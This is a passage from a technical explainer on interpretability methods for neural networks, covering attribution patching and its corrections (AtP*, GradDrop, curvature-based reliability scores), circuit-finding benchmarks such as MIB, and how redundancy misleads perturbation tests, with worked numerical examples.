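The second row is the same patch in reverse. Its gradient estimate is only about 4 per cent too low, because the gradient is taken where the curve is still steep. In the third row, the estimate is four times the real change and implies a weight of 2.5, although a weight cannot exceed 1. The estimate has little error for small changes in an unsaturated head, as in the last row.

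Kramár and colleagues found many errors of the first kind in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. For the Barcelona prompt, they ranked every attention component by its true effect and by its attribution patching score. Many components with large effects had low scores, especially queries and keys. The patches to many of these queries and keys had greatly changed an attention weight, which suggests that saturation caused the false negatives.

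Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only from that point on. For a patched query, the estimate becomes:

Î(query) = Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ) × ∂L/∂aⱼ

Here a′ⱼ is the attention weight on position j after the patch. Suppose that in the example L rises by 3 per unit of weight on the first position and does not depend on the weight on the second. The ordinary estimate is 3 × −0.020, or about −0.06. The corrected estimate is 3 × −0.878, or about −2.63. The corrected estimate is exact, apart from rounding, if everything after the attention weights is linear.

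Correcting the queries takes little computation, because a single attention calculation can combine all the queries from one run with the keys from the other. Keys are harder, since each key affects the weights of every later query, and recomputing each softmax from scratch would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. However, patching one key changes only one score per query, so the other weights stay in the same proportion to each other. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the patch raises the first to 0.8, the others fall to 0.15 and 0.05. With this shortcut, correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

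For MLP neurons, taking the gradient at the neuron's output instead of its input avoids much of the same problem. Suppose a neuron uses a ReLU and the patch moves its input from −3 to 2. The gradient at the input is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect. At the output, the patch changes the value from 0 to 2, and the gradient there depends only on the rest of the network. The real patch has the same effect at either point. Kramár and colleagues measured neurons at the output for this reason.

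### Effects that cancel

Gradients also miss components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose patching a neuron raises L by 1.00 directly, but also changes a later layer, which lowers L by 0.90. The total effect is 0.10. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect one by 10 per cent, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. If it overstates the indirect effect by 12 per cent, the estimate is about −0.01, which has the wrong sign.

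A slight curve anywhere between the neuron and the output is enough to cause this problem, even without saturation, as long as the two effects are large compared with their sum. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes a related result for real patches. Copying one part of an internal state into another run can change the output more than copying the whole state, because the rest of the state moves the output back.

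Kramár and colleagues reduce the cancellation with a method called GradDrop. For each layer in turn, they stop the gradient from passing through that layer's contribution to the residual stream and recompute every estimate. They then combine the absolute values, where L is now the number of layers:

score = (1/(L − 1)) × Σ |Î(n) with layer ℓ dropped|

Suppose the neuron in the example is in a 12-layer model and its indirect effect passes through a single later layer.

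| Layer dropped | Number of layers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own layer | 1 | 0 |
| The layer that carries the indirect effect | 1 | 1.00 |
| Any other layer | 10 | 0.01 |

The estimates add up to 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10, which matches the true effect exactly only by luck. In a 36-layer model, the score would be about 0.04. That is still four times the original estimate and might move the neuron far enough up the ranking for someone to test it. The method needs one backward pass per layer, but reusing intermediate results roughly halves the work.

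On the Barcelona prompt, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives among Pythia-12B's neurons. To check whether cancellation had caused these errors, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect, which gives a large ratio when an indirect effect cancels most of the direct one. Two of the three neurons that improved most had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 for components with a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so either its indirect effects cancelled each other or its error had another cause.

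### How well attribution patching finds important components

Kramár and colleagues compared methods by how much computation each needed to find the components with the largest effects. Each method first ranks all the components. The researcher then patches them one by one, starting at the top, until the search has covered the K components with the largest true effects. A false positive adds only one unnecessary rerun, but a false negative can add far more, because the search needs 40,000 reruns to reach an important neuron ranked 40,000th. Nanda makes the same argument for worrying more about false negatives.

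They compared attribution patching with several methods that need intervention access but no gradients:

- Patching components one at a time in random order.
- Patching random sets of components, then comparing the average effect of the sets that contain a component with that of the sets that do not. This resembles the random masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used on images.
- Patching fixed blocks of components and searching the blocks with the largest effects first.
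- Grouping blocks into larger blocks and narrowing the search level by level.

Attribution patching clearly beat all the other methods tested on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. AtP*, which adds the softmax correction and GradDrop, did better still. The remaining false negatives mattered much less when the search had to find only 90 per cent of the important components, which shows that there were few false negatives.

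These results could have depended on carefully matched prompts such as Barcelona and Beijing, where a patch changes little else. The researchers also tried two unrelated passages of text, and attribution patching did only slightly worse. They then averaged over sets of 100 or 120 prompt pairs. Whether two effects cancel depends a lot on the prompt, so averaging removed much of the cancellation and GradDrop helped less. They recommend AtP* for a single pair of prompts and, for a set of prompts, the softmax correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

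AtP* can still miss a component with a large effect, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random sets of the low-ranked components and use the results to estimate an upper limit on the effect of any single one. This needs more reruns, but far fewer than patching every component separately.

The study supports using gradients to choose which components to patch, but gives much less support for trusting the scores themselves. It compared only the ranks of components, not the sizes of their effects, and all the models came from one family. When the researchers patched in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the other run, AtP* did notably worse on one task, and they could not explain why.

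### Larger components

Kramár and colleagues tested single neurons and parts of single attention heads. Nanda found that attribution patching estimates the effects of such small components reasonably well but does badly on large ones, such as the whole residual stream at one position. Replacing a large component usually changes more of the model's state, so the rest of the network can depart further from the linear response that the gradient assumes.

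*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) measured how well attribution patching agrees with activation patching in eight language models. The comparison used 100 pairs of prompts such as "Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Jessica", and covered MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the estimates from attribution patching had essentially no linear relationship to the true effects.

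Their own method, relevance patching, raised this correlation to 0.956. It keeps the formula for attribution patching but computes the backward signal with LRP, the family of altered backward rules introduced earlier. The rules treat several changing quantities as constants, including the attention weights. Such rules did badly on weight-randomization tests with images, but here the researchers judged them by the effects of real patches. Because the attention weights are treated as constant, no signal reaches the queries and keys, so the method cannot find the false negatives that the softmax correction is designed to catch.

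Researchers had suspected that layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it, caused much of the error in large components. A simplified version divides a vector by its length, which leaves (1, 0) unchanged. If a patch replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1), the true output is (0, 1), but the gradient at (1, 0) predicts (1, 1). Treating the divisor as a constant gives the right answer. If the patch instead replaces (1, 0) with (1.1, 0), the true output is still (1, 0). The gradient predicts this correctly, but treating the divisor as a constant gives (1.1, 0). Kramár and colleagues conclude from a similar model that fixing the divisor helps when the original and patched activations point in very different directions and mostly hurts when they are close.

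*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) retrained GPT-2 Small to work without layer normalization, which tested the suspicion that layer normalization causes the errors. Attribution patching on the residual stream was about as inaccurate as before retraining, so layer normalization is probably not the main cause, at least in this small model. The improvement from relevance patching does not contradict this, because relevance patching also changes how the signal passes through attention and the neurons' activation functions.

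Two more recent papers look for the cause in the rest of the network. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) predicts that errors are largest where the curvature of the later layers dominates the effect of a patch. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that, in a test on GPT-2, four components account for 80 per cent of the error.

### Inaccurate scores that still find the right circuit

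Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. They scored edges, the connections from one component to another, by their estimated effects and kept those with the largest absolute scores. On a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, they compared the estimated effects with the true effects of patching each edge. A straight line through the estimates accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27).

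Syed and colleagues also took an edge with an unusually large estimate and moved its activation gradually from its clean value to its patched one. L rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the start overestimated the whole change. The curves for the other outliers they plotted had the same shape, and all were for edges from the model's embeddings. They suggest that a mixture of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the later components.

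The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which the paper interprets as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The curves support this for those outliers, but the slope alone does not support it for edges in general. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so the standard deviations must be almost equal, and the scatter alone is enough to explain the low slope.

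Despite the weak fit, the estimates recovered circuits well. Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching with ACDC, an automated search that patches edges and removes those that hardly affect the output. They tested both against circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. Attribution patching was better at separating circuit edges from other edges on two tasks, and ACDC was better on the third when it used KL divergence.

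Both findings can be true because recovering a circuit only requires its edges to score higher than the rest. For example, if three of a network's six edges form the circuit, those three only need to have the highest scores.

| Edge | In the circuit? | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| B | Yes | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | Yes | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| D, E and F | No | 0 | 0 |

The R² here is 0.28, almost the same as in the experiment. The estimate for C is far higher than the estimate for A, although A matters most. Even so, any cut-off between 0 and 0.4 recovers exactly the right circuit. Real scores seem to follow a similar pattern. On the task with Michael and Jessica, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores above 0.25 or below −0.25.

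The comparison also depends on the hand-made circuits used as the standard of correctness. These circuits are not lists of the edges with the largest patching effects, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that they are imperfect. ACDC also removes edges as it goes, so it measures each later edge in an already altered network. Attribution patching can therefore beat ACDC even though its gradients only approximate the effects that activation patching measures directly. On the documentation task, the best results came from using attribution patching to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

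### The same method on two robot-control models

Gradient estimates that match real patches in one model may not match them in another, even when the models do the same job. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested two models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. They altered the instructions in five ways: using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects that were not in the scene, and deleting the instruction. For each layer of the module that generates the movements, they estimated the effect of copying activations from the run with the original instruction into the run with the altered one, using 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations. They also carried out the real patches for some layers.

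| Model | Correlation with true effects | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

In GR00T N1.7, the estimates closely tracked the true effects. In π0.5, neither correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and p = 0.45). A relationship could still exist, but the p-values imply about 60 comparisons, and if these were independent, a true correlation much above 0.3 would be unlikely.

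The errors in π0.5 were worst when the instruction gave the wrong direction. Attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect for these changes than for any other kind, but the real patches had a negative effect. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the true effects were strongly negative. Leaving out these changes improved the rank correlation, though not enough to make it significant, and the sizes of the estimates were still wrong, with most layers' estimates too small.

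Wulff and Cangelosi suggest two explanations but did not test either. Errors may build up as a change passes through more layers, which would explain why the estimates were especially poor in early layers. Reversed directions may also push the model past a threshold or into saturation. The two models also differ in how the instruction reaches the module that generates movements. GR00T N1.7 uses separate attention layers for the instruction, while in π0.5 the module shares its attention with the part of the model that processes images and text. Because the models differ in other ways too, the comparison cannot show which difference made the gradient fail.

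## Finding and correcting gradient estimates that cannot be trusted

Wulff and Cangelosi had to carry out real patches to discover that attribution patching had failed on π0.5. Patching every component would make the gradient pointless, so a researcher needs a way to decide which scores to check that takes little computation. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang propose screening every component with attribution patching, flagging the scores that look doubtful, and correcting only those. A researcher with intervention access can also patch the flagged components directly. Zhang and Wang flag scores using the curvature of the output, which measures how quickly the gradient changes.

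### The second-order error

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as an activation moves from its clean value a to its patched value a + δ. Let g(t) be the output score L when the activation is a + tδ, so t = 0 is the clean run and t = 1 is the patched run. The true effect is g(1) − g(0). Attribution patching estimates it as g′(0), the slope at the clean run, which equals ∇L · δ.

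Now suppose the slope changes at a steady rate, g″(0). The slope at t is then g′(0) + t × g″(0), and adding up the slopes from t = 0 to t = 1 gives g′(0) + ½g″(0). Taylor's theorem adds a remainder, because the curvature may also change along the way:

true effect = ∇L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of L for every pair of numbers in the activation, and δᵀHδ equals g″(0). If C is the fastest rate at which the Hessian changes along the path, the remainder is at most C‖δ‖³/6. Halving the patch therefore divides the curvature term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight.

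The software can compute the curvature term without building the whole Hessian. It computes the gradient in a form that it can differentiate again, takes the dot product with δ, and differentiates the result to get Hδ, the Hessian-vector product. Another dot product with δ gives the curvature term. This adds one backward pass.

### The reliability score

The reliability score divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the gradient estimate:

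R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇L · δ|

A score of 0.1 means curvature changes the estimate by about 10 per cent. At a score of 1, the curvature term is as large as the estimate and may cancel or double it. The formula divides by the estimate because nobody knows the true effect before patching.

For example, L = 1 − exp(−a) has a slope of 1 and a second derivative of −1 at the starting point a = 0.

| δ | True effect | Gradient estimate | Curvature term | Corrected estimate | R |
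|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 3 | −4.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The correction helps in the first two rows. In the third it overshoots, giving an estimate that has the wrong sign and is further from the truth than the original. Zhang and Wang deal with this by dividing the patch into K equal steps and recomputing the gradient and curvature at the start of each. For δ = 3, three steps give 0.752 and five give 0.885. The limit on the remainder shrinks by a factor of K².

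The saturated attention head from the previous section shows that the flag can identify a bad estimate even when a single correction doesn't fix it. The head's attention weight fell by 0.878, but the gradient predicted a fall of 0.020. The curvature term is −0.079, so R is about 4, which clearly marks the estimate as suspect. A one-step correction only brings the estimate to −0.098, while five steps bring it to −0.920, within 5 per cent of the true value.

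R can also be low when the gradient estimate is wrong. When the gap between the two attention scores starts at 0 and a patch moves it to 8, the gradient estimate is four times too large, yet R is exactly 0 because the sigmoid has no curvature at 0. R describes the curve only at the clean activation, so a low R is little evidence that the estimate is accurate for a patch that moves far from there.

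### Where the error arises

Zhang and Wang tested this approach on models from five families, ranging in size from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B (9 billion). They conclude that most of the error arises downstream, in the network's response to a changed component, rather than in the component's own activation function. Across three model families, the curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750 per cent.

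That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the local correction they tested has the wrong scale. The correction is ½f″(z)δ², where f is the activation function and z is the neuron's input, and it leaves out how strongly the output depends on the neuron.

In their own measurements on Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2 per cent when they took the gradient at a neuron's input and 4.3 per cent when they took it at the output. A real patch has the same effect at either point, so most of the difference probably comes from the activation function between them. This supports the advice of Kramár and colleagues to measure neurons at the output. The downstream explanation is more convincing for attention heads, because the gradient there starts at the head's output.

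### How much the correction helped

The main experiments used three tasks. In the name-completion task, with sentences like the one about Michael and Jessica, the patch swapped the names. The other two tasks were completing facts and completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In both, the patch came from a prompt with one token replaced at random.

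Zhang and Wang measured the error by averaging the absolute errors of the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects, then dividing by the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% |
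| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

On Pythia-410M, one correction step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches too large for a second-order approximation, as in the δ = 3 example. Five steps brought the error down, but only to about four points below that of the plain gradient.

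The errors on the factual tasks are harder to explain. Averaging the gradient along one component's path should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, because of the same identity that connects occlusion to the gradient. On factual prompts with Gemma-2-2B, the five-step correction left an error of 40.66 per cent, and averaging ten gradients left 40.57 per cent. On Pythia-410M's name task, averaging ten gradients left 17.26 per cent and averaging 35 left 18.47 per cent. When two methods leave about the same error and more steps don't help, curvature is unlikely to be the whole cause. Numerical precision may contribute, or the estimates and the reference patches may not measure quite the same thing.

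### How well the flag works

To test the flag, they compared R with the true error for 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M's attention heads and neurons, counting an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50 per cent. Flagging every estimate with R above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the bad ones and missed about 65. It flagged about 1,440 estimates, or 40 per cent of the total, but only 36 per cent of those were bad. Patching every flagged component would take about 1,440 reruns instead of 3,600.

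The saving is hard to predict, because in another of Zhang and Wang's experiments the same threshold on the same model flagged only 7 per cent of components. Correcting those reduced the median error by about 10 per cent. On GPT-2's name task, a stricter threshold of 0.1 gave 97 per cent of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28 per cent of the computation.

Many of the flag's mistakes concern components that hardly matter. On Pythia-410M, a bad estimate had a higher R than a good one 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When components were divided into four groups by the size of the patch or of the true effect, this figure was above 97 per cent in every group except the one with the smallest values, for all the models tested. A tiny effect can have a large relative error without changing anyone's conclusions. Researchers can set aside the smallest patches before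 using the flag, but not the smallest true effects, because only patch sizes are known in advance.

Attribution patching can miss an important component, as it did with head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 (L4H11). Across 50 name-completion prompts, real patching gave this head an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a list of the top 20 would have left it out. The head's R was 1.32, far above the threshold. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Across all the heads, the correction increased the overlap between the estimated and true top ten from 80 to 90 per cent but hardly changed the correlation between the full rankings.

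### Correcting a score or patching the component

The corrected score for L4H11 is still only about half the true effect, while patching the head directly gives the exact value. Patching also takes less computation here. According to the paper, the five-step correction takes ten backward passes per head for each prompt, while patching takes one forward pass. The paper estimates that averaging ten gradients separately for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would take about 25 days on one graphics processor, but patching all those heads needs only 1,024 forward passes per prompt. For a short list of flagged heads, there is little reason to correct the score instead of measuring the effect by patching.

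A correction is more worthwhile when one calculation covers many thousands of neurons. Zhang and Wang say that a single Hessian-vector product can supply the corrections for all components at once. However, this joint product also includes interactions between the patches. Suppose L = a₁a₂ with both activations at 1, and each patch raises one of them to 2. Patching a₁ alone raises L by 1, which matches the gradient estimate. The joint product includes the second derivative that links a₁ to a₂, so the correction raises the estimate from the correct 1 to 1.5. Isolating each component's own curvature takes a separate calculation or a further approximation.

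Exact measurements can also improve the scores of unpatched components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* describes a method that patches a small sample of components, chosen to cover both high and low gradient scores, and subtracts each component's estimated effect from its true effect. It adds the median difference to every unmeasured score, then uses the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. If the differences are −0.02, −0.03 and −0.10, every unmeasured score falls by 0.03, and using the median keeps the one large error from distorting these scores.

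On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this correction lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. But the correction adds the same number to every unmeasured score, which does not change their order, so it is better for estimating the sizes of effects than for finding components the gradient has missed.

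The gains were larger for averages over many prompts. Each component tends to have a similar error on every prompt of a task, so exact patches on a few prompts can provide a separate correction for each component. On factual completion, these corrections reduced the error of the average effects by 75 to 79 per cent without any patching on the prompts being analysed. After a few thousand prompts, the method saves more compute than the initial patching uses.

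### Path averaging and relevance patching

EAP-IG combines edge attribution patching (EAP), the technique Syed and colleagues applied to connections between components, with Integrated Gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, its score is:

score = (u′ − u) · (1/Z) × Σ ∂L/∂v, for k = 1 to Z

Here ∂L/∂v is the gradient at v's input, and the software computes it at Z points between the two prompts. One version mixes the two prompts' embeddings and runs the rest of the model on each mixture, so it needs only Z runs, usually five. Another version mixes the activations one layer at a time, which multiplies the number of runs by the number of layers.

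The embedding version changes all the components together, so its scores do not converge to the effects of single patches, however many steps it uses. When L is the product of two activations, each receives half of the total, as in the earlier x₁x₂ example, although patching either one to zero would remove all of it. Despite the similar name, the embedding version therefore measures something different from the single-component path averages that Zhang and Wang used.

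Relevance patching (RelP), the LRP-based method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, takes only one backward pass. Many language models use the activation function x × σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. Near x = −1.28 its slope is zero, so the gradient gives x a score of zero even though the output is −0.28. RelP treats σ(x) as a constant, which makes the slope 0.22. Multiplying this slope by x gives −0.28, which is exactly the difference between the output at x and the output at zero. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule would use the same slope with a baseline of zero.

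The other rule applies where the model multiplies two signals. If the signals are 3 and 2, their product is 6, and gradient times input gives each a score of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both scores so that they add up to the output. But setting either signal to zero would remove all 6, so RelP's scores are not always closer to the effects of ablation, and its accuracy has to be measured.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

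Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a common test for methods that look for circuits. Its circuit track uses four open language models and tasks that include name completion, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. A method scores every edge in the model, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the highest-scoring edges, from 0.1 per cent of the model to all of it. For each circuit, it replaces the activations on all other edges with their values from another prompt and measures m, the logit difference between the two prompts' answers:

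faithfulness = (m of circuit − m with everything replaced) / (m of full model − m with everything replaced)

If m is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75. A circuit can also score above 1 by leaving out edges that work against the right answer. For example, a circuit with m = 12 would have a faithfulness of 2.

The benchmark plots faithfulness against circuit size and summarises the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so a circuit scores higher if it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so a lower value is better and means the circuit behaves more like the full model. A separate test uses a small model trained to contain a known circuit and measures how often an edge in that circuit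 scores higher than an edge outside it. Guessing would give 0.5.

Mueller and colleagues could run exact edge patching on only a few of these tests because it takes so long. The first three columns below give CMD.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
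| EAP-IG, embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Exact patching was slightly better than the gradient methods on GPT-2 and much worse everywhere else. The benchmark removes many edges together, while exact patching removes them one at a time and can therefore miss redundant edges, just as single-pixel occlusion missed redundant pixels. The result therefore does not mean that a gradient measures the effect of a patch better than the patch itself does.

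However, plain EAP also estimates single-edge effects, so this cannot fully explain why it did better than the exact effects. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching also did worse because it used fewer examples, but that should push its known-circuit score towards 0.5, not down to 0.28. The cause remains unclear, and the result is a reason to test circuits as whole groups even when every single-edge effect is exact.

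The version of EAP-IG that mixes embeddings did best on average over the benchmark's tasks, though plain EAP was close on many and better on a few. Zhang and Wang report that their five-step correction beat both EAP and this version of EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six combinations of model and task. The exception was name completion on Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.29 and the correction had 2.15. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RelP is the best attribution method on the benchmark.

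### Learned attribution and what the scores reward

Combining methods raises the benchmark scores further. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning, which trains a mask to remove unneeded edges. On the benchmark's hidden test data, the average CPR over three tasks rose from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.83. The average CMD stayed at 0.03, so the circuits got better at favouring the right answer without becoming more like the full model.

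A method that learns its scores has since gone much further. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give each component an adjustable score S. At every training step, the software picks a random circuit size k and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1:

weight = σ(S + c), with c chosen so that the weights add up to k

A component with a weight of 0.8 runs on a mixture of 80 per cent of its normal activation and 20 per cent of its activation on the other prompt. The software measures how well the model keeps its original answer and uses the gradient to adjust the scores. Thousands of these steps produce one ranking that has to work at every circuit size. The method still needs gradient access, and after a single step its expected scores are a form of Integrated Gradients. Unlike Integrated Gradients, it keeps testing groups of components and revising their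 scores.

This method had an average CPR of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, and the runner-up had 1.95. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so on average this method's circuits separate the right answer from the wrong one far more strongly than the full model does. The method was also trained to maximise the same logit difference that the benchmark measures. Testing on hidden data rules out memorised examples but does not remove this overlap.

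Arora, Acharya and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others. CPR also gives little weight to small circuits, because circuits containing more than half the model take up half of the horizontal axis. A random ranking scores about 0.25 from that half alone. The researchers propose compactness, which measures how often the circuit still favors the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. CMD is more relevant than CPR for explaining what the full model does.

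### Checking an attribution graph by ablation

An attribution graph shows which components contribute to an output and how they influence one another. To draw one, researchers often replace the original model with a simplified version whose attention weights and other nonlinear parts stay fixed at their values for one prompt. The contributions can add up exactly in the simplified version, but the original model may respond differently when something changes, so researchers need to test the graph by ablation in the original model.

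Arora, Wu and colleagues did this for circuits of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to match a verb to its subject, for example by choosing "like" over "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". They scored the neurons with RelP on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and tested them on 40 new pairs. RelP computes its scores on a simplified version of the model, but they ran the tests on the original.

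The first test set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation, to see whether the circuit could maintain the behaviour alone. The second set the circuit's neurons to their averages, to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 and falls to 0 when all neurons are at their averages. If it is 3.8 in the first test and 0.4 in the second, the circuit alone keeps 95 per cent of the behaviour, and the model without it keeps 10 per cent. The second test is necessary because a circuit can pass the first even when other neurons can also produce the behaviour.

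About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. RelP did better than Integrated Gradients in almost every comparison, with one backward pass instead of ten. The circuits contained only MLP neurons, so they are not the whole mechanism for choosing the verb. Attention still has to carry information from the subject. The tests show that the right neurons are in the graph, but not that every connection between them is correct.

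Interventions on a graph do not always run in the original model. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced graphs in FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. They trained substitutes called transcoders to reproduce each MLP's output using a small number of active features. To test a graph, they strengthened or suppressed some of these features and generated new images. In ten of the experiments, people compared images without knowing which had been altered.

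Features chosen from the graph overrode the model's habitual colour for an object better than the target feature alone did, and they destroyed the object less often than features chosen for being active at the same time. But during each intervention, the edited layer ran through its transcoder while the rest of the model ran normally, so the altered image reflects both the edit and any error in the transcoder. Running the transcoder without the edit would show the effect of that error alone.

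## When perturbation misleads as well

A perturbation measures the exact effect of one change, but that effect can be a poor guide to whether the model depends on what changed. For example, let f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The output stays at 1 if either feature alone is set to zero, and both gradients are 0, so gradients and single removals both assign each feature zero importance. Yet setting both features to zero lowers the output to 0.

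Sweeping one feature would also leave the output unchanged, but Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of 0.5 because the output rises over the first half of the straight path from zero.

### Interactions between features

To detect redundancy, remove two features together and compare the result with the separate removals:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing x₁ − effect of removing x₂

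| Function at (1, 1) | Remove x₁ | Remove x₂ | Remove both | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

In these examples, a positive interaction means either feature can replace the other. A negative interaction means the output needs both, so adding their separate effects counts the same loss twice.

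The Shapley value in the last column is the average amount a feature adds to the output across all orders in which the features could return. For the minimum, whichever feature returns first adds 1 and the second adds nothing. For the product, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each feature averages 0.5 in both cases, so the Shapley value does not show whether one feature is enough or both are necessary.

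Testing every pair of words in a 200-word prompt takes 19,900 runs, and testing all larger groups is impossible. A more practical method is to remove one suspected duplicate, such as one of two mentions of a name, and then test each remaining word again, which takes about 200 runs. If a word has a larger effect than it did before the removal, it probably carried the same evidence as the removed word.

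### Patch size and random masks

Covering a patch of an image removes neighbouring pixels together, but this reveals redundant evidence only if the patch covers every copy of it. Suppose a row has eight pixels and the output is the larger of pixels 4 and 5, which are both 1.

| Patch size | Patch moves by | Patches that lower the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1 pixel | None |
| 2 pixels | 2 pixels | None |
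| 4 pixels | 4 pixels | None |
| 2 pixels | 1 pixel | 4–5 |
| 4 pixels | 1 pixel | 2–5, 3–6 and 4–7 |

The separate patches in the second and third rows miss the pair because a boundary falls between pixels 4 and 5. Overlapping patches detect it, although the larger ones also assign some importance to pixels 2, 3, 6 and 7, which have no effect. A simple check is to recompute the map at two or three patch sizes and with the grid shifted by half a patch.

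Random masking hides many combinations of features, but it estimates each score from a sample of masks. Suppose each mask leaves half the features visible, and a feature's score is the average output when it is visible minus the average when it is hidden. The standard error is then about 2s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the output across masks and N is the number of masks.

If s is 0.2, 4,000 masks give a standard error of about 0.006. A feature with a true effect of 0.01 would then rank below a feature with no effect about 13 per cent of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many masks. You can check whether a map used enough masks by splitting them into two halves and computing a map from each, which needs no new queries. Regions where the two maps disagree are too noisy to interpret.

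### Redundancy inside attention

Redundancy also hides important parts of language models. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe an attention head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Ablating one of the first two attention scores moves its weight to the other position, which holds the same value, so the output stays at 1. Ablating both scores moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

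They compare this to two soldiers firing at a prisoner when either shot would be fatal. Stopping one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so testing the soldiers one at a time makes both look innocent.

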